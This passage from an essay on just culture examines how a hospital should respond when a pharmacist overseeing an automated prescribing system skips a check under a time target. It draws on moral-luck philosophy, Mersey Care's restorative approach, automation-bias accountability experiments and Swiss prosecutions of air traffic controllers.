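|---|---|---|
| No action | The overseer followed the procedure, or could not have discovered the error | Only if, for example, the newer kidney result arrived too late |
| Support, such as counselling | The event distressed the overseer, whether or not they were at fault | Yes, whatever else the investigator finds |
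| Coaching | The overseer has a risky habit that they could change | Yes, for everyone who skips the check, once they have time to do it |
| Restriction of duties | The overseer may endanger others before the inquiry ends | Not on the facts so far |
| Discipline | The overseer was reckless, or knowingly broke a workable rule without a good excuse | Only if, for example, the pharmacist understood a nurse's warning about this dose and ignored it |
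| Referral to the professional regulator | There is real doubt about the overseer's fitness to practise, including their honesty | Possibly, if the pharmacist falsely recorded a recalculation when the screen offered an honest option |
| Prosecution | There is evidence of a crime, which in some countries requires only ordinary negligence | Nothing suggests intent or gross negligence |

These responses run roughly from mildest to most severe, but the people who receive them may see them differently. Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in the Liverpool region, used to suspend many staff while it investigated incidents. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff saw suspension as a punishment, though the trust did not intend it as a judgement. Referral to a regulator can also become a second punishment. *Being fair*, guidance from NHS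 Resolution, the body that handles legal claims against the health service, includes a model charter that forbids using referral in this way.

The same guidance reproduces a checklist from Barts Health, a London hospital trust, for choosing between coaching and discipline. It distinguishes workers who don't know what to do, those who know in theory but can't do it in practice, and those who can do it but don't. Training helps people who don't know, but people who can't do the task in practice need different working conditions. Discipline makes sense only for people who could have done what the rule required. The pharmacist could have followed the rule for this order, but not throughout a whole shift.

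Most of the useful responses are aimed at other people.

| Response to others | Who would have to act | Finding that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target | The hospital | A competent pharmacist can't complete the required steps in the time allowed |
| Redesigning the display | The developer | The screen hides information that would have exposed the error |
| Withdrawing the system | The hospital, or the developer for all its customers | The errors are too dangerous to tolerate during repairs, or no workable check exists |
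| Compensation | The hospital and the developer | They are liable for the patient's loss, or choose to make it good |
| Apology | The hospital, and the pharmacist if both they and the patient are willing | The patient came to harm; an admission of fault also requires a finding of fault |

Changing the target and the display would make everyone's orders safer. Coaching would help only the one pharmacist, and only for as long as the pharmacist could miss the target without serious consequences. If the hospital only coaches the pharmacist, the target will still leave no time for the check the hospital is asking for.

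The wording of an apology should depend on the findings too. "We are sorry that you were hurt" is appropriate on the first day, when nobody knows what happened. Once the investigator has timed the check, the patient deserves something more specific, such as "We are sorry that we set a target which left no time to check your dose."

### Seven short cuts and one injury

Seven of the hospital's ten pharmacists skip the check, and one of them now has a badly injured patient. If all seven handled similar orders, each had a one in seven chance of being the first to hurt someone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed such cases as *moral luck*, which arises when people judge someone differently because of something outside that person's control. In one of his examples, a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement may face a manslaughter charge if somebody is walking there, but has committed a much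 smaller offence if the pavement is empty, even though he drove just as badly.

The argument for treating the seven alike is that people deserve blame only for what they could control. The pharmacists made the same choice with the same knowledge, and none of them controlled which order would carry the false label. So the pharmacist whose patient was injured deserves no more blame than the other six. Disciplining only that pharmacist would also teach the others very little.

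Nagel saw that this argument is hard to limit. The pharmacist did not control the hospital's target either, and somebody with the same habits in a quieter pharmacy might never have been tempted to skip a check. People don't choose most of their temperament. If we set aside everything that depends on luck when judging conduct, there may be nothing left to judge. Nagel thought this was a real paradox and did not claim to have solved it.

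The hospital can act fairly without solving the problem of moral luck. Its records show who else departed from procedure in the same way, so it can treat them all alike, whatever the results. It also knows what target the overseer had to meet, so it can allow for that pressure. It can't correct for every accident of upbringing, but no employer tries to.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, offered a partial defence of punishing only the unlucky. He argued that if everyone who takes a certain risk has the same chance of punishment, the system is like a lottery in which they all hold a ticket, so it treats them equally. But a lottery is fair only if the players could have declined to play, and the target made it hard for the pharmacists to decline.

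The argument for treating the one pharmacist differently comes from Bernard Williams, who debated moral luck with Nagel. He thought that the lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel something that a bystander would not, which he called *agent-regret*. We would think less of a driver who felt only a bystander's sadness. In the same way, the pharmacist has a reason to explain what happened to the patient and to apologise, and the six colleagues do not. (Kiener's theory of answerability supports the same conclusion.)

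These two arguments are compatible. The injury gives the pharmacist a special duty to the patient, but it doesn't give the employer a reason to punish the pharmacist more than the other six. The employer also shouldn't enforce that duty by ordering the pharmacist to apologise, since the patient would learn nothing from a forced apology.

An injury can still lead to evidence that distinguishes the pharmacist from the others. If the investigation finds that this patient was obviously dehydrated and that the pharmacist had noticed, the pharmacist's choice was worse than the usual short cut. The hospital may then respond more severely, but it should do the same to a colleague who ignored an equally obvious sign and whose patient was unharmed.

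### Retributive and restorative just culture

Employers use the just-culture tests to judge how bad a person's conduct was and choose a proportionate consequence. Kaur and colleagues, who include Sidney Dekker, call this *retributive* just culture. They contrast it with *restorative* just culture, which starts with the questions of who has been hurt, what those people need and who has a duty to provide it. The restorative approach draws on older traditions of justice that schools and youth courts have also adopted. Under it, people give an account of what happened so that others can learn from it, whereas on the retributive view the account is closer to a debt they have to settle.

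In the hospital case, the patient needs treatment, an honest explanation and probably money. The hospital has to provide the explanation, with the developer's help, and the two companies' insurers may argue about the money later. The pharmacist may need counselling and a way back to normal work. The other pharmacists need time to do the check, and facts about the accident before rumours spread. A manager who asks the questions will quickly reach the target and the label, which might come up only at the end of Reason's decision tree.

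The restorative questions don't establish whether somebody is dangerous. A pharmacist who invents recalculations may have hurt nobody yet, so "who is hurt?" would have no answer. The patient may also say they need to see somebody punished, and the restorative approach gives no clear reason to refuse. If the hospital alone decides who must meet each need, it can be as generous to its own managers as any disciplinary panel, so the patient or an independent person should take part in that decision. Even Mersey Care kept suspension for cases with evidence of a threat.

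A sensible hospital would ask the restorative questions after every injury and ask about culpability only when it had evidence of recklessness or dishonesty.

### What happened at Mersey Care

Before 2016, staff at Mersey Care feared blame, and half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events. Over 18 months the trust replaced many investigations with conversations among everyone involved in an incident. It also froze most suspensions, removed judgemental language from its policies, and trained volunteers to promote the new approach.

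Kaur and colleagues compared the trust's records from before and after the change. Disciplinary and suspension cases in its two operational units fell 44%, from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7–18% a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. The researchers also estimated an economic benefit of about £2.5 million, roughly 1% of the trust's costs.

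The fall in suspensions is weak evidence that behaviour improved, because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people. The rise in reports shows greater openness only if the real number of incidents stayed about the same, which the researchers assumed. They did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

The £2.5 million also depends on the researchers' assumption that half of the savings came from the new culture, which they did not support with a calculation. They found savings of about £5 million a year, including £4 million in salaries. Salary costs, corrected for inflation and acquisitions, also moved unevenly. They were £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in the first year after it and £154 million in the second, so most of the saving came from a single year.

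The researchers acknowledge that the period was short and that they had no comparable trust as a benchmark. They interviewed mainly managers, including some who had led the change. Two of the five authors worked for the trust, and Dekker's ideas had inspired the programme.

Much of the fall in cases may be due to a simple form. More than half of the trust's disciplinary investigations had ended with no case to answer before it introduced the form, which made managers gather information and write down their reasons before starting one. According to NHS Resolution, the trust considered this probably one of the most significant causes of the reduction. Barts Health also reported far fewer investigations in the first year of its checklist, and a smaller gap between white and ethnic-minority staff in their likelihood of being investigated. A hospital could copy the form without adopting the rest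 of the philosophy.

Later figures are larger but no better as evidence. In a good-practice account published by NHS England (2019), the trust reported 54% fewer disciplinary investigations over two years, although its workforce had more than doubled. Northumbria University later reported reductions of 85% in investigations and 95% in suspensions while advertising a course on restorative just culture that it runs with the trust. The evidence supports the claim that an employer can discipline far fewer people without an obvious collapse in reporting or staffing, but it doesn't show that restorative practice made patients safer.

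### Whether blame makes overseers careful

Supporters of punishment can reply that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their mistakes. Experiments partly support this, though the effect depends on what people have to answer for.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used simulated flights with an automated aid, like those in Skitka's NASA report. Students who expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Making students accountable for the speed of their responses, or for how well they tracked the moving target, did not reduce these errors.

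The hospital has set up the unhelpful kind of accountability. Managers can see at once who released fewer than 40 orders in an hour, but nobody routinely asks a pharmacist how they knew a dose was right. Asking that question about a few sampled orders each week would bring the hospital closer to the kind that worked.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify combat targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

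Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may arise because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Professionals already answer to employers, regulators and their own consciences, so making them accountable to one more party may have little effect. A pharmacist is more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

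None of this is evidence for harsh punishment. Having to explain a decision to an experimenter is much milder than losing a job, and a hospital can demand explanations without threatening anyone. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know the audience. Disciplining the pharmacist now can't improve the decision that hurt this patient. It could affect colleagues' later decisions, but they know which managers they have to satisfy.

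Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and that a researcher was present in earlier experiments. He ran an experiment without a researcher in the room. Half of the 40 participants expected an interview about a computer game, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The groups' scores differed, but that may be because the second group thought the game didn't matter.

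### Whether fear of blame makes oversight worse

People who know their audience may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who must answer to others may favour an algorithm's advice if they expect those others to value it. An overseer could likewise expect "I followed the system" to sound better after an accident than "I overruled it". The experiments on physicians give this fear some basis, since laypeople thought slightly less of a physician who rejected standard advice from an AI system. But the experiments did not test whether fear of judgement makes overseers agree with the system more often, and that claim still rests mainly on argument.

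EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008) gives more direct evidence that fear suppresses reports. It describes an air traffic organisation where incident reports fell by 50% in the year after controllers were prosecuted over a runway incident. Some controllers admitted filing a report only when somebody else, such as a pilot, was likely to file one too. Another refused to let colleagues use an incident in training, even without names, because of the risk of legal trouble.

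The 50% figure comes from one organisation's own account, with no comparison group, so something else could have contributed to the fall. EUROCONTROL also mentions contrary evidence that prosecutions after accidents have not reduced reporting of lesser incidents, even within the same organisation. It suggests that controllers see an accident as a different kind of event, and don't conclude from the prosecution that reporting a near miss is dangerous.

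This would make the hospital's treatment of harmless errors especially important. Staff may accept a severe response to a pharmacist who knowingly gave a patient a dangerous dose, but they are more likely to stop reporting if someone gets into trouble for admitting a skipped check that hurt nobody. Such reports could have warned the hospital about the label before the injury.

### When prosecutors become involved

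An employer can promise not to punish honest mistakes, but it can't make that promise for a prosecutor. Courts in many countries are not supposed to use official accident investigation reports as evidence, but EUROCONTROL found that the protections were generally weak and that courts routinely used the reports or their preliminary findings. Even where a report is inadmissible, a judge may have read it. So an investigator who writes "the pharmacist failed to perform a mandatory check" may influence a criminal case without meaning to.

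Swiss prosecutors have won a conviction against an air traffic controller over an incident in which nobody was hurt. On 12 April 2013 a Ryanair aircraft and a TAP aircraft came too close together over the Napf region near Lucerne, and warning systems worked as planned. According to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019), the federal criminal court convicted the controller of negligent disruption of public transport, and when his appeal failed he became the first Swiss controller with a legally binding conviction. The law firm VISCHER explains that modern aircraft carry warning systems that can correct a controller's error, but that this did not help him. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, complained in *The Swiss Justice System is setting new unheard-of standards* that the courts had convicted an individual for a shortcoming of the system.

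Another Swiss controller had reported his incident himself. Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture* gives the account of his employer, the air navigation company Skyguide. Neither the internal nor the external investigation gave grounds for disciplining him, and a district court acquitted him, but the Zurich High Court then convicted him. For anyone deciding whether to file a report, his case is more worrying than Napf. Skyguide warned that such convictions would weaken safety culture. This was a prediction by his employer, but it is consistent with the 50% fall that EUROCONTROL described.

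The case for prosecution is stronger when somebody has died. Swissinfo's *Swiss air traffic controller appeals military crash conviction* reports that a military court convicted an air traffic controller of negligent homicide and gave him a suspended fine after an F/A-18 fighter crash killed a trainee pilot. An appeal court also found the controller guilty, but it acquitted a second pilot who had departed from some of the rules and then corrected the deviations. Neither judgment was final, according to Swissinfo. The pilot's acquittal suggests that departing from procedure did not by itself settle guilt, even in a homicide case.

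Prosecutors can also charge people whom an employer might prefer not to punish. Five years after the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted three Skyguide managers of negligent manslaughter and gave them one-year suspended sentences. According to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), the judge said the managers had taken too little care by leaving one controller in charge. The court also fined the person responsible for maintenance work on the night of the collision. After the Uber crash in Tempe, only the operator was convicted of a crime. A good reason to oppose a ban on prosecuting anyone after an accident is that it would protect managers as well as overseers.

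Several European countries have tried to manage the conflict without such a ban, and EUROCONTROL found eight kinds of arrangement. In some places a judge must approve a case before a prosecutor can proceed, and in others the prosecutor works within the aviation regulator. Some organisations relied on less respectable methods, such as a safety database that could "disappear" under pressure, or investigations that lasted until the time limit for prosecution had passed. EUROCONTROL does not recommend these methods, which might protect a reckless controller just as well as an honest one.

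A good agreement would settle in advance who decides whether to involve the police and let the prosecutor hear from independent practitioners before bringing charges. EUROCONTROL concludes that clear arrangements make the legal consequences more predictable and that expert involvement makes unfair proceedings less likely. Hindsight can bias experts too, but they can more easily recognise where a colleague's attention was and which unwritten rules applied. An agreement could also keep voluntary reports out of the prosecutor's file, so the police would have to gather evidence from other sources.

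But no agreement can change the definition of a crime. If ordinary negligence is enough for guilt, as it is for the Swiss offence of disrupting public transport, a court may convict someone for what every safety specialist would call an honest mistake. Only legislators can raise that threshold to gross negligence.

Legislation also needs somebody to enforce it. The European aviation regulation requires each member state to name a body to implement its just-culture protections. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) reported that 11 states had failed to do so, and that the Commission had started infringement proceedings. Reporting had increased under the regulation, and the accident rate had fallen from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights, but the Commission could not establish how much of the fall was due to the regulation.

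Before asking the pharmacist for a written account, the hospital should explain who may read it. It can promise not to use an honest account to discipline the pharmacist, but it should not promise confidentiality that a court could override. The pharmacist may want legal advice first, and the hospital shouldn't treat that as a sign of guilt. Meanwhile, it can use the system's logs, the screen and a stopwatch to learn most of what it needs to protect other patients.
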